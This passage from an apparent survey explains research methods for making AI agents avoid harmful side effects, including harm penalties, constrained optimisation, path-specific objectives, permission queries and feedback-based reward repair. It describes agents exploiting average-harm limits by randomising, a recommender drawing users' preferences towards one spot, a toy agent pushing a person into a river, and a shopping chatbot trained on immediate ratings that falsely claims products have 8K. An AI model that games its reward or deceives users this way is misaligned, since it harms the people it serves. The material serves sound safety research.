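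The rest of this argument is analysis rather than a result from these papers. The correlation may arise partly from a common cause, the agent's own freedom to act. An agent that is trapped, broken or switched off will do badly at almost any goal, including the right one. But an action can harm people without affecting the agent's freedom, as leaving peanut traces in the kitchen did.

Harm also need not take away anybody's options. In the following example, a household robot can choose between four ways of doing its job:

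| Action | Task reward | Auxiliary value lost | Harm to people | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round the vase | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Break the vase | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Pull down a shelf | 7 | 8 | 8 | −1 |
| Run a loud motor at night | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7 |

For the first three actions, the loss of auxiliary value equals the harm. If the robot had never run its motor at night, the two would be perfectly correlated in a log of its actions. But the motor's noise keeps people awake without making any auxiliary goal harder to attain. Pulling down the shelf and running the motor are equally rewarding before the penalty is added, but afterwards the robot always runs the motor, which is the most harmful choice. The penalty prevents harms that lower auxiliary value but can steer training towards other harms, much as correcting a reward model for length can lead training to exploit another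 feature.

The experiments also suggest that preserving random goals and protecting something specific don't always go together. In the gridworld with the person, AUP did much better than the ordinary agent when the true objective penalised bumping into them, but no better on a typical random objective. In SafeLife, four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, although more goals should give better coverage if the correlation is broad. The agent may not have learned to pursue the extra goals well, so the SafeLife result is weak evidence against the correlation.

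A designer could test the assumption by training agents with and without the penalty and comparing the harm they cause. The test should include harms that leave the agent's own abilities intact, such as noise, allergens or a loss of privacy. Adding auxiliary goals based on people's needs would cover some of these harms, but the designer would first have to identify those needs.

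## How can a reward count harm itself?

The household robot that ran its motor at night kept people awake without making any goal harder to reach, so a penalty on lost options missed the harm. A designer could instead subtract harm to people directly from the reward, but this requires defining harm in a way a program can calculate. Under the most widely accepted account in philosophy, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it.

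Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this comparison into a formula. They begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Survival is 80 per cent with either treatment, so a reward for survival can't distinguish them, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have recovered without it.

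### Harm compared with a default action

Let a be the action taken, x the circumstances, y the outcome and U the person's utility. The designer chooses a *default action* ā for comparison, such as giving no treatment. The *counterfactual harm* of the action is then

$$h(a,x,y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,Y_{\bar a})-U(a,x,y)\}\;\middle|\;a,x,y\right].$$

Here Y_ā is the outcome the same person would have had under the default action. The formula averages over the uncertainty that remains about that outcome once we know what actually happened. Because the loss can't go below zero, one person's gain never cancels another's loss. Swapping the two utilities inside the brackets gives the *benefit*.

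Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the allergy is as common among patients who would recover untreated as among those who would not. Under these assumptions, half of the 20 per cent of patients whom treatment 2 kills would have survived without it.

| Treatment | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

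Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments here. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To change this, they subtract harm with a weight λ:

$$V(a,x,y)=U(a,x,y)-\lambda\,h(a,x,y).$$

Any λ above zero favours treatment 1.

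Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested 80 dollars and expects a return of 100 dollars, with a standard deviation of 100 dollars. Her software assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain 10 dollars, or cancel the investment and return the 80 dollars. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, because it can reduce the variance by shrinking or cancelling the investment. An assistant that penalises harm, with leaving the investment alone as the default, never lowers Alice's expected return. But it multiplies the investment by 20 unless λ is above about 12, because the expected harm of about 158 dollars is much smaller than the expected gain of 1,900 dollars.

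Penalising harm can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a third treatment has a survival rate of 85 per cent and an expected harm of 0.1. With λ at 1, its score is 0.75 and treatment 1's is 0.8, so the agent chooses treatment 1 and 50 more patients in every 1,000 die. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 to treatment 2. But a patient who can't find out whether they are allergic might care only about their chance of survival. The value of λ is an ethical choice that the formula doesn't determine.

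The formula also requires the person's true utility. If the designer uses the proxy instead, the penalty covers only losses in the proxy. In the garden, a penalty based on the lawn's health would not count damage to the vegetables.

### Why a reward based on outcomes can become harmful

Perhaps a designer could avoid counterfactuals by asking people to score what the agent does. If people scored deaths after treatment 2 lower than deaths after treatment 1, the agent would learn to avoid treatment 2. Richens and colleagues call this kind of objective *factual* because it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome.

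They prove that for every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes the objective favour a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The theorem covers the default action and two others, and assumes that the best outcome of each is better for the person than the worst outcome of any other.

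Suppose, for example, that a change in manufacturing removes the allergen from treatment 2 and introduces it into treatment 1, so that each now works as the other used to. The lower score for deaths after treatment 2 still makes the agent choose treatment 1, which now kills people who would have recovered. Retraining doesn't help, because survival is still 80 per cent with both treatments and the new data look exactly like the old.

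The theorem shows that a harmful change exists for every factual objective, but not that such a change is likely. Richens and colleagues also prove that maximising V never selects a needlessly harmful action under any conditions, provided the agent calculates harm from a correct causal model of those conditions. After the treatments swap, an agent could not tell from survival rates that its old model was wrong, and if it kept using that model, it would make the same mistake as the factual agent.

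### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the penalty on aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia. They used a published model of how the daily dose affects symptoms, fitted to data from randomised trials, and took a dose of zero as the default. Expected improvement was greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. They also report that a lower dose can reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the improvement.

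These percentages make the result sound more important than it is. With the listed parameters, a dose of 19.3 mg improves the symptom score by about 10.4 points on average, with an expected harm of about 0.005 points. At 17.3 mg, the improvement is about 10.3 points and the expected harm about 0.001. "Harm" here means only that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug, so the figures leave out other side effects.

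The calculation also assumes that part of the random variation in a patient's symptoms would be the same at any dose, so it cancels out when doses are compared. This can't be checked with the trial data, because no patient was observed at two doses under identical conditions.

### The dispute over defaults

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm relative to a *default utility* instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome below the default utility and an alternative event would have caused a better one. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them, so the default is the utility of having none and Batman has not harmed him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default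 would be the utility of receiving them, and Batman would harm him by keeping them.

Richens and colleagues reach the same verdicts by changing the default action. The two accounts seem to differ over a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues object that if standard care is the default action, the doctor counts as causing no harm, because prescribing the drug was the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the drug did cause harm compared with no treatment. Their reply is sound, but it leaves the designer to choose the right comparison. A reward that used standard care as its default would never penalise standard care, even when it hurt patients.

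The accounts also differ over harms that would have happened anyway. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, Bob is no worse off than if Alice had left him alone. Beckers and colleagues can still count the robbery as a harm because their definition lets them hold some facts fixed in the comparison, such as Eve's not robbing Bob. Richens and colleagues instead restrict the comparison to chosen causal paths, here the direct path from Alice's action to Bob's loss. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives the modeller too much freedom.

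Richens and colleagues object in turn that if we hold facts fixed, we blame too many people. They imagine an officer who doesn't rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot the soldier if the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

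Richens and colleagues' formula is easier to use for training an agent. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that applying their definition is computationally intractable in general, though they expect the models used to judge harm to be small. Their definition would also be hard to apply to a drug dose that can take any value.

Both accounts still require judgement. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that finds a stationary car in its way and swerves into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Let his utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. If the default action is to do nothing, the swerve benefits Bob by 0.5 and does him no harm. Bob claims that he would have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and alerting him is the default, the swerve harms him by 0.5. Bob and the manufacturer can agree on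 every fact about the crash and still disagree about which default to compare the swerve with. Choosing an inaction baseline for an impact penalty involves a similar judgement.

### What a randomised trial leaves open

Even after choosing a default, the designer has to find out what would have happened under it. A randomised trial shows how often people recover with a treatment and without it, but each person receives only one of the two. Suppose 60 per cent recover with treatment and 50 per cent without. The treatment might harm nobody, or it might harm 40 per cent of patients, as these two populations show:

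| Type of patient | Least possible harm | Greatest possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 10% |
| Recovers only with treatment | 10% | 50% |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0% | 40% |
| Never recovers | 40% | 0% |

Both populations produce the same trial results. In general, if p₁ is the recovery rate with treatment and p₀ the rate without, the share of people harmed lies within these bounds:

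$$\max\{0,\;p_0-p_1\}\;\le\;\text{share harmed}\;\le\;\min\{p_0,\;1-p_1\}.$$

A larger trial makes the two recovery rates more precise but doesn't narrow the range of possible harm, which is 0 to 20 per cent for both of Richens and colleagues' treatments. They get harms of 0 and 10 per cent from assumptions about how each treatment works.

Likewise, a trial that compares a new policy with an old one can show that the new policy is better on average without showing how many people it makes worse off.

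Knowing more about the patients can narrow the estimate of how many the treatment harms. Suppose half the patients in the trial have a certain gene. Among them, 100 per cent recover with treatment and 40 per cent without, so the treatment can't have harmed any of them. Among the other half, 20 per cent recover with treatment and 60 per cent without, so it harms between 40 and 60 per cent of them. The overall recovery rates are still 60 and 50 per cent, but we can now tell that the treatment harms between 20 and 30 per cent of all patients. The designer could also prevent this harm by withholding the treatment from patients without the gene.

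A simulator can show both outcomes for the same simulated person, but only as accurately as it models how people respond.

A cautious designer could penalise the highest expected harm consistent with the data. In the original trial, the treatment raises expected utility by 0.1 and could cause an expected harm of up to 0.4. An agent penalised for the full 0.4 would withhold the treatment if λ were above 0.25, even though the treatment may harm nobody.

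### Subtracting an estimated harm rate

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the idea to a series of decisions. In its opening example, four patients each face two choices between surgery and medication. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but surgery gives a worse result than medication in half of the cases. Choosing surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and cuts the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

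They define the utility of action a at time t as

$$R_t(a)=Y_t(a)-\beta\,\Pr\left(Y_t(a)<Y_t(a')\mid X_t\right),$$

where Y is the outcome, X the recorded state of the patient and a′ the reference action. The probability is the *harm rate*, the share of people in that state who would do worse under a than under a′, and β is its weight.

The method first uses existing records to estimate the harm rate for each recorded action, and subtracts β times that rate from the recorded outcome. A standard algorithm, *fitted Q-iteration*, then learns from the adjusted records which actions give the best long-run return.

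To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues make two main assumptions. One is that no confounder has gone unrecorded. Randomising the actions would make this true, but would not settle the second assumption, which is about how a person's outcomes under the two actions are related. For this they use a *copula*, a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. With a normal copula and normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is

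$$\Phi\left(\frac{r(a')-r(a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{a'}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

where r is the average outcome of an action in the given state, σ its standard deviation, and ρ the correlation between the two outcomes for the same person. The data can't reveal ρ, because nobody experiences both outcomes.

Suppose the new action has an average outcome of 6 and the reference action 5, each with a standard deviation of 2. The harm rate then depends heavily on ρ:

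| Assumed correlation, ρ | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| −1 | 40% |
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

Li and colleagues recommend trying a plausible range of values to see whether the conclusions change.

They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each covering 60 months, with four possible combinations of drugs. The table gives their estimates for ρ = 0.

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
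|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Penalises harm, β = 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| Penalises harm, β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 38.3% |

Across all the tested values of β and ρ, the penalty reduced the harm rate by 51 to 76 per cent and the outcome by 6 to 19 per cent. The method also caused the least harm in the simpler simulations.

Li and colleagues calculated the HIV figures with the same kind of harm estimate they used in training, so the figures are not an independent check on harm. The harm rate they report for each policy that doesn't use the penalty is also the same at every value of ρ, although the formula makes the rate depend on ρ. The table therefore doesn't show how uncertain a given policy's harm is.

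Li and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the learned policy's harm approaches that of the best policy for the chosen β. That harm may still be high. The proof also requires accurate estimates of the harm rate, and these estimates depend on the assumed ρ.

The harm rate also compares only the immediate outcomes of two actions, so the corrosive drain cleaner would have a harm rate of zero if it worked well on the day it was used. Later damage to the pipes can lower the agent's return only if the outcome measure includes the pipes' condition, and even then the damage does not get the extra weight that the method gives to harm.

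### Setting a limit on expected harm

A designer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than how many points of reward a unit of harm is worth. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent maximises its expected return subject to a limit on some other expected total. If J_Y(π) is the return from policy π, J_H(π) its expected harm and δ the limit, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_Y(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_H(\pi)\le\delta.$$

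The usual way to solve it is to turn the limit back into a penalty, using the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\beta)=J_Y(\pi)-\beta\left(J_H(\pi)-\delta\right).$$

While β is fixed, the term βδ is the same for every policy, so the agent trains exactly as it would with a harm penalty of weight β. The algorithm then measures the harm and adjusts the weight:

$$\beta\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\beta+\kappa\,(J_H(\pi)-\delta)\},$$

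where κ sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises while harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. Li and colleagues point out that a policy trained with a given penalty also solves the constrained problem for a suitable δ.

An agent can exploit the limit because it applies to average harm. Take the earlier choice between doing nothing, working carefully and working recklessly, with rewards of 0, 5 and 10, and treat the impacts of 0, 2 and 3 as expected harm. No penalty weight makes careful work the best option. With a limit of 2, an agent that must choose one option will work carefully. But an agent that can choose at random does better by working recklessly two-thirds of the time and doing nothing otherwise, which earns 6.67 on average with an average harm of exactly 2. Whenever it works recklessly, the expected harm to people nearby is still 3.

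Separate limits for different people or places would prevent some of this. The designer would still need to measure the harm, and if the data are consistent with anything from 0 to 40 per cent, the designer can't enforce a limit of 10 per cent without further assumptions. When the total is discounted, harm in the distant future also counts very little towards the limit.

### Removing the incentive to use a pathway

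Sometimes nobody can say what would count as harm. A designer may not want a recommender system to manipulate people's political views, but have no acceptable way to score those views. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world *delicate* if it is vulnerable to deliberate influence and it is hard to specify a reward for it. Their method removes the agent's incentive to influence the delicate part.

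One method starts from an influence diagram and removes the arrows through which the agent's actions affect a delicate part of the environment. In training, the agent receives the reward it would have earned if that part had developed as it would under a default action, so it gains no reward by changing that part.

In the simplest example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. With the path-specific objective, training calculates the reward as if the person were still standing there, so pushing them earns nothing and the agent takes the long route.

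The agent can still push the person by accident. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random 10 per cent of the time, it sometimes pushed the person and then took the short way, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. Its average fell from 1 to 0.9 on a scale that also deducted 11 points for pushing.

They also tested the method in a simulated recommender system, treating users' preferences as delicate. This slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, so even random recommendations changed their preferences.

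Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues say this seems hard to prove. In the office, the method would stop the cup-clearing robot from gaining when the staff become untidy, but the robot would still clear every cup because that is its job, and the staff might still stop washing up. The method would also not protect the vase, since the robot never had an incentive to break it.

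Training also requires an estimate of how the delicate part would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify the necessary effects over more than one step. They suggest simulating a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how the delicate part changes, or holding that part at its current value. All three reduced the drift by similar amounts in the recommender simulation.

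### Penalising changes in what people want

A penalty on the change itself can also cover accidental influence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating, before deployment, how a recommender would change users' preferences. They train a neural network on records of what past systems showed users and what the users chose. The network infers each user's preferences from those choices, then predicts step by step how the preferences would change under a new recommender.

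To judge the predicted changes, they compare them with *safe shifts*, which are changes the designer is willing to trust. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the *natural shift*, which they approximate by predicting how preferences would develop if the recommendations were random. If x_t is the item a user chooses at step t, u_t the user's preferences under the new recommender and u_t^safe the preferences under a safe shift, the distance between the two is

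$$D=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[x_t\cdot u_t-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

Each product measures how much the user values the item under one set of preferences. If the user values an item at 0.9 now but would have valued it at 0.4 after a natural shift in preferences, the item adds 0.5 to the distance. A recommender that trains people to like what it offers therefore receives a large penalty.

In simulations, the network predicted changes in preferences almost as well as a method given an exact model of the simulated users. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement drove users' preferences towards one spot. One that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree, although it had no incentive to plan such a change. By Carroll and colleagues' measure, the long-run recommender was 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40 per cent worse than a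 recommender trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained to keep preference shifts safe, but it still generated engagement.

Using the method on real people would be harder. The network has to predict the effects of a recommender that nobody has used yet, which is plausible only if the records cover many different systems. Carroll and colleagues also assume they know how preferences lead to choices. Even with perfect predictions, the distance would miss some changes because it covers only the items that users choose. If a recommender stopped showing local news and people lost interest in it, that loss would add nothing to the penalty.

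The penalty can also discourage changes that people would welcome. Someone might come to love chemistry through good recommendations that a random system would never have made, and the measure could treat this much like being drawn into gambling. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback because they don't expect anyone to write a complete list of safe shifts.

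## How can people teach an agent which side effects matter?

A reward that penalises harm depends on someone deciding what counts as harm. In the methods described so far, the designer made most of these decisions in advance, for example by choosing a default action or a weight on other people's future returns. But a designer may not know that a carpet is delicate or that a box holds glassware, while the people who live or work with the agent often do. The agent can ask them, or learn from how they treat their surroundings and how they react to what it does.

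### Asking before changing anything

Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe the world as a list of features, such as the position of a box or whether a door is open. The agent knows that it may change some features and must leave others alone. It treats any feature it is unsure about as locked until the user says otherwise. If x(s, a) is the occupancy of each state and action, the agent solves

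$$\max_x\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x(s,a)=0$$

for every state s in which a locked or unknown feature has changed. Further constraints ensure that x describes behaviour that is possible in the environment.

This rule may leave the agent with only a slow route, or none at all, so it needs to ask for permission. Asking about every feature would annoy the user, so Zhang and colleagues have the agent work out which answers could affect its plans. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and its fastest route crosses a carpet, so it puts the carpet on a list of things to ask about. If the carpet is off limits, the best remaining route involves moving a box and opening a door, so the robot adds these to the list. It repeats this process until the list stops growing. The robot doesn't ask about another box and another door in the room, because it would have no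 reason to touch them whatever the user said.

If the user will answer only a few questions, the robot chooses them by *minimax regret*. The regret of a question is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different one, and the robot picks the question whose worst possible regret is smallest. Suppose the robot may ask about only one feature, and its permitted route takes 10 minutes. Crossing a carpet would cut this to 4 minutes, opening a door would cut it to 6, and opening the door and moving a box would cut it to 5.

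| Question | Worst case | Time after asking | Time after the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | Carpet locked, door free | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Door | Door locked, carpet free | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Box | Carpet free | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The robot asks about the carpet. Permission to move the box would be useless by itself, because that route also needs the door.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a small grid containing ten carpets. The method always found a set of questions with the smallest possible worst-case regret, and it needed much less computation than checking every set. Its advantage over a quicker method that picks features greedily was largest when all ten carpets mattered and the robot could ask about four. A badly chosen question wastes the user's time but does not make the robot less safe, because the robot still acts only on the permissions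 it has.

Sometimes the agent starts with no permitted route. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh present an algorithm for this case, designed so that the agent asks about as few features as possible before finding a safe policy or proving that none exists. In their experiments, the algorithm chose nearly optimal questions with much less computation than a method that guarantees the best ones.

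Both methods depend on the agent's list of features. A cleaning agent whose model doesn't include the pipes will never ask whether it may corrode them. A simple yes can also permit too much, since a user who lets the robot cross the carpet may not expect it to do so fifty times a day. Zhang and colleagues suggest allowing more detailed answers, for example that the robot may leave a door open as long as it closes it by the end. The agent then has more possible questions to choose from.

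### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

Impact penalties assume that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses the same idea to infer what people want. For example, a vase that has stood unbroken in a busy room is evidence that somebody has been careful around it.

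Their algorithm imagines what a person, Alice, might have done before the robot arrived. It assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of features of the world, such as the number of broken vases, and that she usually, but not always, acted in her own interest. For any set of weights θ, the probability that she would have left the room in its present state s₀ is

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{possible pasts}}p(\text{past},s_0\mid\theta).$$

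The algorithm looks for the weights that best explain the state of the room, mildly assuming that the weights are small. The robot then maximises the inferred reward plus λ times the reward for its task.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, each time choosing between two equally long routes, one of which would break the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, she would take each route half the time, and the vase would have only a 1 in 32 chance of surviving all five trips. If she did care, it would certainly survive. A robot that initially considered both possibilities equally likely should, on seeing the vase intact, be about 97 per cent sure that she cares.

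Shah and colleagues compared the method with a penalty for any change to the listed features and with relative reachability, in six small gridworld tests:

| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase near Alice's route | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fragile moving train | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Apples to harvest, no task reward | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
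| Train needs batteries, reward includes train | Pass | Pass if penalty is small | Pass if penalty is small | Pass |
| Train needs batteries, reward omits train | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The apple and battery tests show that a plain penalty on change can't identify the changes people want. In the apple test, a basket already contained two apples, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted more and picked them. In the battery test, the robot had to use up a battery to keep the train running, and both penalties counted using the battery as damage. The robot correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but because one battery had gone since she started, it also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries.

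In the last test, the vase was not near any sensible route from Alice's starting point to her goal. It would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival gave the robot no evidence of her preferences, and the robot broke it. When Shah and colleagues withheld Alice's starting point, the algorithm also considered starting points from which she would have had to walk around the vase, and the robot avoided it.

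In the garden with the shared water tank, the method could help because the vegetables would have died if the owner had sent all the water to the lawn, so their survival suggests that the owner wants them. But the algorithm would need a model of how the tank works, and someone would have to include the vegetables among the features. Shah and colleagues gave their algorithm a complete model of each gridworld and a hand-chosen list of features, and they describe these assumptions as unrealistic.

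People also need some things that they do nothing to maintain, such as oxygen in the atmosphere. A robot that looked for signs of human care would find none there, so it would not learn to protect the oxygen. Shah and colleagues, who give this example, say the problem matters little for household robots but could become important for more capable systems.

### Learning a penalty from approvals and corrections

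People can also give the agent feedback on what it does. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model of the task leaves this effect out. The remedies it proposes include having the agent learn from user feedback and changing the environment, which here might mean rolling up the rug.

In an *approval*, the user tells the agent whether an action was acceptable in a particular state. A *correction* gives the agent more information, because the user rejects its action and also shows it a better one. The agent can use this feedback to predict how people would judge actions it hasn't tried, and penalise those they would probably reject.

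In the following example, a user has judged 20 pushes of the box:

| Surface | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Bare floor | 9 | 1 |
| Rug | 2 | 8 |

If the penalty for a rejected push is 5 points, the expected penalty is 0.5 points on the bare floor and 4 on the rug. The agent should therefore accept a detour around the rug if it lowers its task reward by less than 3.5 points. But if its sensors can't distinguish the rug from the floor, it sees 20 similar pushes, 9 of which the user rejected for no apparent reason, and expects a penalty of 2.25 points everywhere. It then has no reason to take the detour. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't help, and the designer would have to give it a way to recognise rugs.

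People also react only after the agent has acted, which may be acceptable for a rug that somebody can wash, but not for permanent damage. For the same reason, an agent that has never pushed a box near a staircase has no feedback about doing so, and has to guess from what people said about rugs and floors. An agent can avoid both problems by asking permission first, but only for effects that its model already includes.

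### Rating a reply after seeing its consequences

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' replies. A rater who judges a reply right after reading it must guess what will happen if someone follows its advice, and the reply can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on such ratings rewards a model for making people too optimistic. They propose *hindsight simulation*, in which another model simulates what the user does next and how it turns out, and the rater sees the simulation before rating the reply.

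Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation and s the state of the world. EU(s, z) is the expected utility of what the user then does. An immediate rating reflects the *foresight value*, which averages over what the user believes about the world, b(s | z). A rating after the simulation reflects the *hindsight value*, which averages over the simulating model's beliefs, P_W(s):

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[EU(s,z)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}[EU(s,z)].$$

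A misleading reply changes z and therefore what the user believes, so it can raise the foresight value without improving anything. It also changes what the user does, but it can't change the simulating model's estimates about the world, provided that model makes them without the conversation as input.

Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot can see the features and prices of three products, while the customer has to ask. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product gets −1. A suitable purchase is worth the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying 500 dollars when 400 would have been enough is worth 0.8. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it:

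| Chatbot's reply | What the customer expects | What the customer does | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely says that one has 8K | A suitable television | Buys it | −1 |
| Says that none has 8K | Nothing suitable | Buys nothing | 0 |

People would probably rate the false reply higher immediately, but the true one higher in hindsight. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K, while the model trained with hindsight said that none did.

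For each kind of advice, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. As training on immediate ratings continued, simulated customers became more satisfied, but their true utility fell below zero. When training used hindsight ratings instead, both rose. Chatbots that recommended restaurants or advised on courses showed a similar pattern.

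They then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios and assigned half to each model. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
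|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. These ratings correlated significantly with true utility among people who used the hindsight model, but not among those who used the other. How well a rating predicts utility can therefore depend on how the rated model was trained.

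This is good evidence that hindsight made the chatbot more honest about the products, but weaker evidence about harm in general. Participants were given their requirements, the chatbot's answers were written in advance, and one fact about the product was enough to show whether a purchase had gone wrong. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

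Some of the gain in honesty carried over to other tasks. After training only on shopping, the hindsight model averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up information, where higher is better, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 for the model trained on immediate ratings. The differences were smaller on a measure of sycophancy, where lower is better. The scores were 0.667 for the hindsight model, 0.685 before training and 0.700 for the model trained on immediate ratings.

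### Correcting a reward that is mostly right

Learning a whole reward from people's judgements takes many judgements, and much of the effort may go into teaching the agent things that the designer could easily have written down. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and learn only a correction, g:

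$$r_{\text{repaired}}(s,a,s')=r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

Here s′ is the state that follows action a. The method trains a policy on the current reward, then shows people pairs of *trajectories*, which are complete records of a run. One trajectory in each pair comes from the trained policy and the other from a reference policy, and people say which they prefer. The method adjusts g to fit their answers, trains a new policy and repeats.

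It assumes that people are more likely to prefer a trajectory the further its total reward exceeds the other's. If r(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, then

$$P(\tau_1\text{ preferred to }\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\tau_1)-r(\tau_2))}}.$$

The garden example shows how a correction could work. An owner who compares a week under the old rule with a week under the controller that killed the vegetables will prefer the old week. But the proxy scores the old week 2 and the new week 6, which implies only a 2 per cent chance of that preference. If the correction g subtracts 6 points from the new week, its total falls to 0 and the chance rises to 88 per cent.

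Adding 6 points to the old week would have fitted the answer equally well. But this would reward the controller for copying everything the old rule did, including its mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore discourage such corrections by adding two terms to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L(g)=L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\overline{\left[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\right]}_{\text{proxy right}}+\lambda_2\,\overline{\left[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\right]}_{\text{proxy wrong}}.$$

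L_pref measures how badly the repaired reward fits people's answers, and each overbar denotes an average over pairs of trajectories. The λ₁ term discourages correcting the proxy on pairs it already ranked correctly. On pairs it ranked wrongly, the λ₂ term discourages changing the score of the trajectory people preferred, so the method mostly lowers the score of the other one. Both weights shrink over time, in case the proxy errs in some other way.

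One correction may not be enough. If g applied only to weeks when the lawn scored 6, the controller might keep the lawn at 5 and leave the vegetables at 2. The owner would then have to compare that week with the old rule too.

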